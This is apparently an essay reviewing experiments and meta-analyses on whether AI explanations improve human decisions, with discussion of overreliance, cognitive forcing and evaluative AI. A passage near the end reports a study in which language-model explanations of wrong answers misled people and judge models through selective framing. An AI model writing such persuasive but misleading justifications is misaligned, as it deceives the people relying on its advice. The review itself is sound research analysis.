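*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) makes a careful comparison between people and ChatGPT. It uses data from four earlier experiments in which 382 people saw balls or marbles drawn from one of two containers and had to say which container they came from. It gives ChatGPT the same sort of task, fits a statistical model to both sets of choices, and measures how far each falls short of the best possible answers. The task suits this comparison because probability theory supplies the right answer. But it involves no AI advice or explanation, so even a perfect match would be little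 evidence of whether a busy loan officer reads a chart explaining an AI's advice.

To justify using simulated officers, researchers would have to run the same explanation experiment on real officers and on the model, and check that explanations changed the behaviour of both by similar amounts. They would have to check this separately for right and wrong advice. The experiment should be new, since the published results of an old one may be in the model's training data. Matching average accuracy isn't enough, because two groups can be equally accurate while failing on different cases. Running more simulations gives a more precise estimate of what the model does, but doesn't reduce any difference between the model and people.

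Until a model passes such a check for a similar task, its answers should not count as evidence that an explanation helps people. Researchers can still reasonably use the model to rehearse an experiment, which can reveal ambiguous instructions, missing information or a payment rule that rewards the wrong choice.

Hullman and colleagues recommend using a simulation to calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from the information, as in the biopsy example. This simulation doesn't need a language model. If the gain is tiny, researchers should change the task or the payoffs before recruiting anyone.

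## Whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice

Adding explanations to an AI's advice improves people's decisions only slightly on average, and the best-run experiments don't settle whether there is any average benefit. A few experiments have found large improvements, though, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular bank or factory.

### The average across experiments

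A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The most complete one on explanations is by Haag, who searched three databases and then citations. This produced 235 reports of experiments that used feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples and measured how well people did a task. Only 27 met the remaining conditions. Haag excluded 82 for lacking a suitable control group and 47 for their design, mainly because the same people saw several versions of the system. The rest had no right-or-wrong decision to score (37), gave explanations at some point other than during the task (19), asked people to predict the model's output (15) or lacked a necessary statistic (8).

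The 27 reports contain 33 studies, and Haag made two comparisons. The results are standardised mean differences, meaning the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

- advice with explanations against no AI: 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), from about 4,600 people;
- advice with explanations against advice alone: 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), from about 7,700 people.

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person with explained advice would outscore one without AI about 64% of the time, where 50% means no effect. A difference of 0.09 means that someone with explained advice would outscore someone with advice alone about 52.5% of the time. Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore comes from the advice rather than the explanation.

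*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) is a typical case. People predicted incomes from census data or whether defendants would reoffend. They tended to do better with the AI's predictions than without them, but adding decision rules that explained the predictions did not detectably improve their performance further.

An earlier synthesis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found almost the same average benefit over advice alone from much less evidence. It covered nine articles and estimated the benefit at 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30). The two syntheses share some articles, so their results aren't independent. Schemmer and colleagues counted a statement of the AI's confidence as an explanation, while Haag counted it as part of the advice.

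### Weaker experiments found larger benefits

Haag also assessed each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist from medical research. The checklist covers how researchers assigned people to groups, whom they excluded afterwards and whether they could have picked which results to report. Haag rated seventeen studies as low risk, twelve as raising some concerns and four as high risk. The table shows how much explanations added to the AI's advice in each risk group and for each type of explanation.

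| Studies included | Benefit over advice alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

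The benefit was more than five times as large in the weakest studies as in the soundest, and differences this big between the three risk groups would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.02). Four high-risk studies are not many, but dropping them is enough to make the overall result compatible with no benefit. (Haag calls the 0.11 for the middle group statistically significant, which doesn't fit with an interval that includes zero.)

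The ratings were also fairly lenient. Haag rated a study as low risk if its only problem was that it wasn't preregistered, and preregistration is uncommon in many of these fields. If some of those studies reported only their better results, even 0.05 could be too high. A statistical test for missing unfavourable studies found no sign of them.

In the comparison with no AI, studies at low risk of bias found a benefit of 0.62 and those with some concerns found 0.37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the evidence that advice helps people doesn't depend on the weaker studies, unlike some of the evidence that explanations add to that benefit.

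The type of explanation made no detectable difference (p = 0.49). Only feature attributions have an interval that excludes zero, but this doesn't show that they work better than examples or counterfactuals, for which there was less evidence and the intervals are wide. Counterfactuals could be as good as attributions or clearly harmful.

Each of these rows also averages over very different tasks. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits what the person has to work out, and cites two experiments that point that way. In a medical image task, explanations of why the AI gave its answer took less mental effort than counterfactuals and led to better decisions. In an investment task, the same kind of explanation changed how much weight people gave to different facts about a borrower, and sometimes made their decisions worse. Haag's suggestion is plausible, but Haag didn't have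 the data to test it.

### How a small average can hide large effects

The interval around an average shows how precisely researchers know the average, not how much the effect varies from one setting to another. To show that variation, statisticians calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall.

For the comparison that gave an average of 0.07, Schemmer and colleagues report a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74. If accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations in the next study could lower people's accuracy by six points or raise it by seven. Haag's figures imply a narrower range of roughly −0.35 to 0.5, if the comparisons were all about the same size. That range still includes positive and negative effects several times larger than the average.

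Most of this variation came from a few unusual results. When Haag removed five of the 68 comparisons between explained advice and advice alone, the average stayed at about 0.10 and the remaining comparisons varied little more than they would by chance. This suggests that most of the explanations tested so far made little difference, and that a handful helped or harmed a lot. It doesn't prove that explanations had the same effect in all the remaining comparisons, because removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike. Someone designing an explanation would learn more from the few unusual results than from another estimate of the average.

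Gains and losses can also cancel out inside a single experiment, if explanations lead people to accept more right advice and more wrong advice.

### Two experiments with large benefits

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the strongest positive results. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers looked for defects in photographs of 200 circuit boards. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI score from 0 (certainly defective) to 100 (certainly faultless). Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists judged whether 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

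The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards people caught and the share of good boards they passed. Heatmaps raised it from 88.6% to 96.3% for the boards and from 79.1% to 83.8% for the X-rays. These are standardised differences of roughly 1.0 and 0.5, compared with an average of 0.09 in Haag's synthesis, which includes neither experiment. People with heatmaps took no longer than people without them, at about five seconds per board and ten per X-ray.

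The rates that Senoner and colleagues report make it possible to work out where the improvement came from:

| Average per person | Circuit boards | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 200 | 50 |
| Right answers from the AI by itself | 195 | 45 |
| Right answers with the score alone | 186.6 | 35.5 |
| Right answers with score and heatmap | 197.1 | 39.5 |
| Gain from accepting more right advice | 9.9 | 4.4 |
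| Gain from overruling more wrong advice | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from people accepting correct advice that they would otherwise have rejected. Factory workers with heatmaps overruled more of the AI's mistakes (96.9% against 86.4%), but the AI made only five, so this hardly affected the total. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of their AI's mistakes (50.8% against 57.7%), though one or two confusing X-rays could account for that, since only five of the AI's scores were wrong. Still, the X-ray experiment does not support the idea that heatmaps help people catch an AI's errors.

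Heatmaps also didn't help the radiologists find more lesions. Both groups found 90.4% of them, compared with 71.4% for the AI. But radiologists with heatmaps raised fewer false alarms, about 10 rather than 14 among the 43 X-rays without a lesion. This is why they slightly outperformed the AI on balanced accuracy (83.8% against 82.2%), although the AI gave more right answers in total. Whether they or the AI did better depends on how much worse it is to miss a lesion than to send a healthy patient for another scan.

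### What the two tasks had in common

In both experiments, the AI was right more often than people who saw only its score, and nobody told participants how accurate it was. Participants rejected a lot of good advice, so anything that made them accept more of it would have improved their results. Telling them the AI's accuracy might have produced some of the same gain without a heatmap. Neither experiment had a group that was told the accuracy, or a placebo group that saw uninformative heatmaps.

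The heatmaps also pointed to something people could check. A worker who sees a marked spot on a circuit board can compare it with the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. A loan officer who learns that the loan's length raised the risk can't make a similar check, because nothing in the application shows whether the applicant will repay. Workers had only about ten seconds for each board, so knowing where to look must have been useful in itself.

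Expertise seems to have mattered less. When the researchers repeated the factory task with Mechanical Turk volunteers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the 7.7-point gain for factory workers.

This account fits the results, but two experiments on inspecting images can't confirm it. Having an image to look at is not enough, since saliency maps often failed to help in the review of 68 user studies. The circuit-board heatmaps may have been unusually useful because they marked differences from a faultless board, which is what the workers were looking for. An ordinary saliency map may just highlight the whole object.

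The experiments were also easier than real inspection because defects or lesions appeared in 14% of the images, more than these workers and radiologists would normally see. Both groups saw the same proportion, so it shouldn't have created the difference between them, but the size of the benefit might change when defects are rare.

### People with AI against the AI by itself

Factory workers with heatmaps did better than the AI by itself, which is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

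The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments shows this clearly, because it used the same design and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
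| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who are close to guessing, as participants were with the hotel reviews, can't tell which advice to reject.

Whether the AI explained its advice had no significant effect on either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to dividing the work between people and AI. But this test is weak evidence against explanations, because the experiments with explanations differed in many other ways from those without. Haag's comparison is better suited to the question because it uses people randomly assigned to see explanations or not within the same experiment.

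The same caution applies to a newer result in favour of explanations. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, so that the synthesis could be updated continually. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers on generative AI. As before, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. This time, though, people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave explanations (p = 0.002). The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and they tested many other factors without correcting for the number of tests. The gain is also measured against people without AI, so it could be larger because the AI gave better advice in the experiments with explanations.

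### Outcome feedback

In most of these experiments, participants had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis and found that only 10 had given any participants outcome feedback, which means telling them the right answer after each case. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

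Feedback on outcomes could make explanations much more useful. Suppose a credit model makes most of its mistakes when it relies on the purpose of the loan. A loan officer who sees both the explanations and the outcomes could notice this and start to distrust advice based on the loan's purpose. Without the outcomes, the officer couldn't tell which explanations accompany unreliable advice.

The results fit this idea. When people had explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the human or AI alone by 0.31 (interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by an estimated 0.30 (interval −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback mattered.

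The figure of −0.31 comes from a comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone, so it doesn't mean that explanations did harm. People given advice without explanations might have fallen just as far short. The positive figure rests on only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. Judging by a list in the team's preprint, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026), those 24 must come from just four of the ten studies with feedback.

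None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who give feedback may also choose tasks that people are good at, and skill at the task is associated with better combined results regardless of the explanations. Berger and colleagues added the other known differences between the studies to their model one at a time, and the association with feedback kept the same direction. That helps, but it can't rule out unrecorded differences or the combined effect of several differences. They call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary the chance to learn. In the preprint, they wrote that explanations help "only when" people can check the AI's reliability through feedback, but they changed this to "mainly when" in the published article.

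Feedback can help only if it arrives soon enough to be useful and reveals some pattern in the AI's mistakes. Berger and colleagues looked at three datasets that recorded every decision in order, and found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when the task contained signals that helped them judge it. A lender could avoid the delay in feedback by training loan officers on old applications whose outcomes it already knows.

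### What the exclusions leave unknown

Haag excluded some experiments that might have shown more benefit from explanations, including those in which people read explanations to learn a task and then worked without them, as in the pension experiment. Haag also excluded tasks with a numerical answer, such as estimating a price. Accuracy was the only measure, so an explanation that saved time, or kept someone alert to mistakes over months of use, would not have counted as helpful unless it also led to more right answers during the experiment.

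The 2024 synthesis covers a wider range of tasks, but its experiments were short and artificial. All 370 results came from laboratory or online settings where people had no other work to do at the same time, and about nine in ten came from single-session experiments. An officer who sees thousands of recommendations a year might learn to use the explanations well, or might stop reading them.

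## Why explanations lead people to accept wrong advice, and what reduces it

Explanations often make people accept more of an AI's advice without making them much better at telling which advice is wrong.

### People and an AI of equal accuracy

In many earlier experiments, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so people could improve just by following its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) prevented this by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. American crowd workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive (the AI was right on 84% of each set) or answered 20 LSAT questions (the AI was right on 65%). Each group had about 100 people, who learned after each case whether they had been right. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right,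 which they could not do by simply copying the AI.

The comparison group saw only the AI's advice and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for the recommended LSAT answer. On the beer reviews, people got 82% right without the AI, 89% with its advice and confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over advice and confidence alone on any of the three tasks. Explaining the recommended answer tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and LSAT questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong.

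People could already tell from the AI's confidence figure where to be careful. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI got seven wrong among the 25 it was least confident about and one wrong among the other 25. The experiment therefore shows that explanations added little to a good confidence figure, but they might still help when advice comes without one.

With the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI's advice was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so people soon learned to be wary. That may be right, but each set of reviews contained only eight wrong recommendations, so a few unusual reviews could have produced the result in either set.

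### Explanations as a sign of competence

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely evaluate each explanation. Instead, they form a general opinion of how good the AI is, and they think better of it because it gives explanations at all. This habit is reasonable with colleagues, since someone who can give reasons has probably thought about the question, but it fails with software that attaches reasons to every output, right or wrong. If this account is correct, explanations should make people more likely to accept both good and bad advice, and the content of the explanations should hardly matter.

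The beer and LSAT results fit this, as does an experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019), in which empty explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong, and accuracy barely changed. Doctors also agreed with an AI more often, and after less thought, when it explained its advice on the individual case, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*.

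But the kind of explanation also matters. When Buçinca's team had people judge the fat in meals, they resisted wrong advice much better if the explanation showed photographs of similar meals than if it listed ingredients. In the maze experiments described next, explanations that were tedious to follow made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong advice.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

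*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats overreliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking advice against what they would gain from it. In its simplest form, checking is worthwhile when:

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals this × value of avoiding the mistake > cost of checking

An explanation gives people more reason to check the AI's advice if it makes checking less work or more likely to succeed. If reading the explanation takes as long as doing the task, as it does for many LSAT arguments, they have no more reason to check than they would without it.

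Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this on 731 people in five studies. A simulated AI picked one of four exits as the way out of a maze, and in most of the studies it was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Some of the studies reused participants from earlier ones as comparison groups.

| What the researchers varied | New participants | Effect on overreliance, or on the value people put on explanations |
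|---|---|---|
| Maze size, and whether people saw the route | 340 | The route reduced overreliance in 50×50 mazes, with no detectable effect in 10×10 or 25×25 mazes |
| Route drawn, or written as "left, up, right…" | 170 | Overreliance was higher with written directions |
| How obvious the AI's mistake was | 31 | None of the 15 people who saw the route turn blue after crossing a wall accepted wrong advice |
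| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per maze | 114 | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| Pay that people would give up to have an explanation | 76 | They gave up more for drawn routes than for written ones, and more in larger mazes |

The effect in the biggest mazes was large, with an estimate of 1.74. If that figure is in log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of accepting wrong advice were nearly six times as high without the route. The effect of the bonus also makes sense, because if the AI is wrong one time in five, someone who checks perfectly earns an average of a fifth of a cent more per maze at the lower rate and ten cents more at the higher one.

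The researchers had predicted a benefit in the 25×25 mazes too, but did not find one. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough, but researchers could explain away almost any null result this way unless they measure difficulty beforehand. The team had also started two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, and stopped both early when the effect did not look large. Many participants had skimmed the longer passages, so these were not much harder than the short ones. The team chose mazes after this, so mazes are a favourable case for finding a benefit.

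*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found further signs that people limit their effort. Participants predicted whether students would drop out of university, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that case didn't follow it. The AI had agreed with all of them on that case. In general, people spent about 46% less time on their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one. This makes sense if the aim is to save time, but it gives people little chance of catching mistakes they share with the AI.

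### Whether the answer can be checked

Thinking harder about an explanation doesn't help if the explanation has no bearing on whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves an individual decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. A person can check a route drawn through a maze much faster than they could find one. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

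Feature attributions rarely allow this kind of check. They can reveal an obvious mistake, such as an AI diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one, and a doctor who rejects its reasoning still has to make the diagnosis.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and check whether people working with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People with the AI did better in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let them verify the AI's advice. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the AI's advice and confidence had been enough to produce the improvement without explanations.

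This pattern is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already available. One of the five successes, a trivia experiment, is also doubtful, because Bansal and colleagues (a team that included Fok and Weld) had listed it as a case where people with the AI did not beat the AI alone.

Other results do fit. Factory workers could compare the spot marked by a heatmap with a faultless circuit board, and they improved a lot. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

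Fok and Weld also make a prediction that would be easy to test. Suppose the AI says which of three exits has the shortest route. Drawing all three routes should help people tell right advice from wrong, but drawing only the route to the recommended exit shouldn't, because people can't compare it with the others. If explanations work only as a sign of competence, neither drawing should help.

The three accounts are mostly compatible. The effort of checking affects whether people read an explanation, their general opinion of the AI guides them when they don't, and the explanation's verifiability limits what they could learn from it. Verifiability may be the hardest of these to improve for loan officers, who have no equivalent of the faultless circuit board to check against.

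### Why lowering trust doesn't solve the problem

Making people more suspicious of AI advice, perhaps with a warning on every screen, can reduce how much wrong advice they accept, but it also makes them reject good advice. In the earlier example, the loan officer who saw advice without explanations got 72 of 100 applications right. In cases where only the officer or the AI was right at first, this officer switched to the AI's answer 15 times when it was right and three times when it was wrong. If a warning cut both numbers by a third, the officer would avoid one mistake but make five new ones, and would get only 68 applications right.

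Making people more suspicious of AI advice in general improves their accuracy only if most of the answer changes it prevents would have been to wrong answers. Researchers who test a remedy therefore need to measure both overreliance and underreliance, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does. In the LSAT experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, less trust overall would have helped people little, because their main problem was misjudging which questions to follow the AI on.

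People also cannot avoid accepting some wrong advice because, as Fok and Weld point out, one of two borrowers with identical applications may repay while the other defaults.

### Making people answer first or wait

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Buçinca and colleagues tried three versions, in which people had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button if they wanted it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, and all the AI groups got explanations.

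| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, but people still did far worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people without AI did. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the advice was right, so forcing probably also led people to reject some correct advice. No group received advice without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations caused the overreliance.

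The three versions did not differ detectably, but they would take different amounts of a bank's staff time. A 30-second wait adds 20 minutes to a day with forty files. Requiring staff to answer before they see the AI's advice means they do the whole assessment every time, which removes much of the time saving that may have been the reason for buying the AI.

Users may also object to the forcing designs, which they rated as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that users' preferences conflict with their performance, because people who liked or trusted their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

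The researchers conclude that forcing helped people high in need for cognition more, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, high scorers improved from 8% to 29% correct in choosing which ingredient to remove, and low scorers improved nearly as much, from 9% to 26%. On the stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement, only high scorers improved significantly.

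A gentler option is to tell people when to think harder without telling them what to do. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an experiment in which such prompts improved game players' immediate decisions less than recommended moves did, but also led to better play in the moves that followed. Measuring only the prompted moves would have understated the prompts' benefit.

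### Evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes dropping the AI's recommendation, arguing that it makes people fixate on one answer, which the usual explanation then justifies. In Miller's alternative, called evaluative AI, the person proposes an answer and the software shows the evidence for and against it. The software can also narrow down the options. For example, a prototype for skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the prototype shows that the lesion's colour and bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it.

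Miller thinks this suits the way experts work, and cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Those who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on a standard statistical measure:

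weight of evidence = log(probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

For instance, if a nearly empty account is twice as common among people who default as among people who repay, it has a weight of ln 2, or about 0.69, towards default. A fact that is more common among people who repay has a negative weight. This approach raised accuracy and reduced reliance on the AI compared with giving a recommendation, but it slightly increased underreliance.

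But showing both sides doesn't always help. In the experiments by Bansal's team, some people saw the AI's recommendation with highlights for both positive and negative sentiment. They were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the confidence figure, and a smaller share of them found the explanations useful than of people in other groups. They still got a recommendation, so the experiments didn't fully test Miller's idea.

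The main drawback of evaluative AI is the effort it takes to use. Miller asked the audience at a talk to choose between an adviser who announces an answer and one who only comments on yours, and all but three of more than 100 people preferred the second. That is weak evidence of what people want at work when they have many files to get through. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation, and Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence as well. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when there is time to explore the options. It might suit a decision on a large commercial loan, but it would not suit forty routine applications that must be decided in a morning.

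### The AI's record on similar cases

A less demanding remedy is to show how often the AI has been right on cases like the current one. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, describe an experiment on this with 272 Americans, who predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000. One group had no AI, and the other four saw its prediction:

- with nothing else;
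- after learning that it was right 80% of the time;
- with its confidence in each prediction;
- with its accuracy for similar individuals, plus the overall 80%.

To find similar individuals, the researchers trained a small decision tree on where the AI had made mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups for which the AI had different error rates. Participants practised on ten people and then judged 40 more, with feedback after each answer. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40.

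Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that showing people the AI's record on similar cases improved their decisions, while stating its overall accuracy did not. An overall figure is the same for every case, so it can't show which advice to doubt. The record was especially useful when the AI was confident but wrong. People who made better decisions did not report understanding the AI any better.

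The evidence is less clear than this summary suggests. In their 2025 account of the experiment, Behzad and colleagues say that any information about the AI's performance improved results, and that showing the AI's record on similar cases was only slightly better than showing a confidence score at helping people judge when to trust it. The two accounts also give different overall figures. The 2026 article makes recommendations for doctors, but the experiment's participants were lay people judging incomes.

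The result for confident mistakes is also hard to explain. The researchers chose the cases so that the confidence score and the record on similar cases were always both above 80% or both below it. For four of the AI's eight mistakes, both were above 80%, so the record gave no obvious warning. Any benefit on those four cases must have come from something else, such as a less extreme number or greater care in general.

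People may also need practice with figures like these. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), the AI's confidence scores misled people at first, but over repeated trials people learned to adjust for them, even when high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong.

Showing the record adds one number to the screen, but calculating that number requires a bank to have enough past cases with known outcomes. If the AI was right on 16 of 20 similar applications, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A low figure can also cause underreliance. An officer who sees that the AI is right on only 65% of similar cases may start overruling it, which lowers accuracy if the officer would be right on only 60%.

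## Explanations written by language models

Software calculates a feature attribution from the model it explains, so a different model gives different scores. When a language model explains its own answer, it just writes more text, which is usually fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. That text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The same model could write equally readable paragraphs for refusing the German loan and for approving it.

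*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) tested explanations that language models wrote for wrong answers. The explanations could make those answers look correct to both people and other models acting as judges. The models often reframed the question or mentioned only the details that suited the answer. The human raters disagreed a lot with one another, so the study is better evidence that such explanations can mislead than of how often they do.

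A written explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, because the reader can treat it as an argument about the case. For example, a loan officer can check a claim that approved applicants usually borrow for about 18 months. But the officer may be impressed by the explanation and not check the claim. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2025 study in which people tended to overestimate a language model's accuracy when it gave an explanation.

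### Explanations compared with probabilities

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on students. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, which was either a paragraph by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a different model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed after they saw the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61), but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

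Everyone saw an explanation at the last step, so the rise in confidence might have come from a third look at the puzzle rather than from the explanation. Participants may also have had a reason to be surer, because the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. The reported percentages imply that it was right in only 108 of the 206 trials analysed, or 52%.

The numbers people quote come from the second experiment, in which 100 students each attempted ten hard puzzles. The 20 students without AI got 24.6% right. The rest were split into four groups of 20 that all saw the AI's answer. One group saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap, or the AI's probability for each of the eight options. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students who saw the written explanation corrected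 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probabilities.

According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and stated that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". In August 2026 the researchers posted a revision under the present title. It still includes the two percentages, but the test for a difference among the four AI groups gives p = 0.055, and the researchers now conclude in the abstract that no single kind of support is best for every task.

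A p-value of 0.055 means that if the four kinds of support were equally good, the groups would differ at least this much about one time in 18. The usual threshold is one in 20. The difference between 0.049 and 0.055 is too small to justify believing the finding at one value and dismissing it at the other, and the result doesn't show that explanations and probabilities work equally well. Several other features of the experiment matter more than whether the result met the threshold.

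Turning the percentages back into counts helps:

| Correct answers | With written explanation | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (120 answers) | 101 | 91 |
| AI wrong (80 answers) | 13 | 30 |
| All (200 answers) | 114 | 121 |

People with explanations corrected 17 fewer mistakes than the comparison group. Each group had 20 people, who each saw four mistakes. People with explanations made up for more than half of the difference by accepting more correct advice, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The two groups were also the lowest and highest of the four, and choosing the extremes after seeing the results tends to exaggerate a difference. By the sample size formula given earlier, two groups of 20 can reliably detect only a standardised difference of about 0.9. Cohen and colleagues did no power analysis in advance.

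A bigger problem is that the two groups saw different mistakes. One group saw answers and explanations from Claude, while the other saw answers and probabilities from DCNet, a network built for these puzzles. The researchers chose each group's puzzles so that six answers were right and four were wrong. If Claude's four mistakes were on harder puzzles, people would have corrected fewer of them whatever they had read.

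"Corrected" is also a stricter test than "caught", because someone who recognized a bad explanation but then chose another wrong panel counted as a failure. The probabilities could help people choose another panel, because they showed which one the AI ranked second.

Written explanations may have made people worse at correcting mistakes on these puzzles, but this experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effects of the model and the puzzles. A repeat could separate these effects by giving every group the same answers from the same model.

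### Reasons the reader can check

The third experiment used LSAT questions, and this time the written explanations did best. ChatGPT-5 advised four groups of 20 students on ten questions, again giving six right answers and four wrong ones.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
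| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
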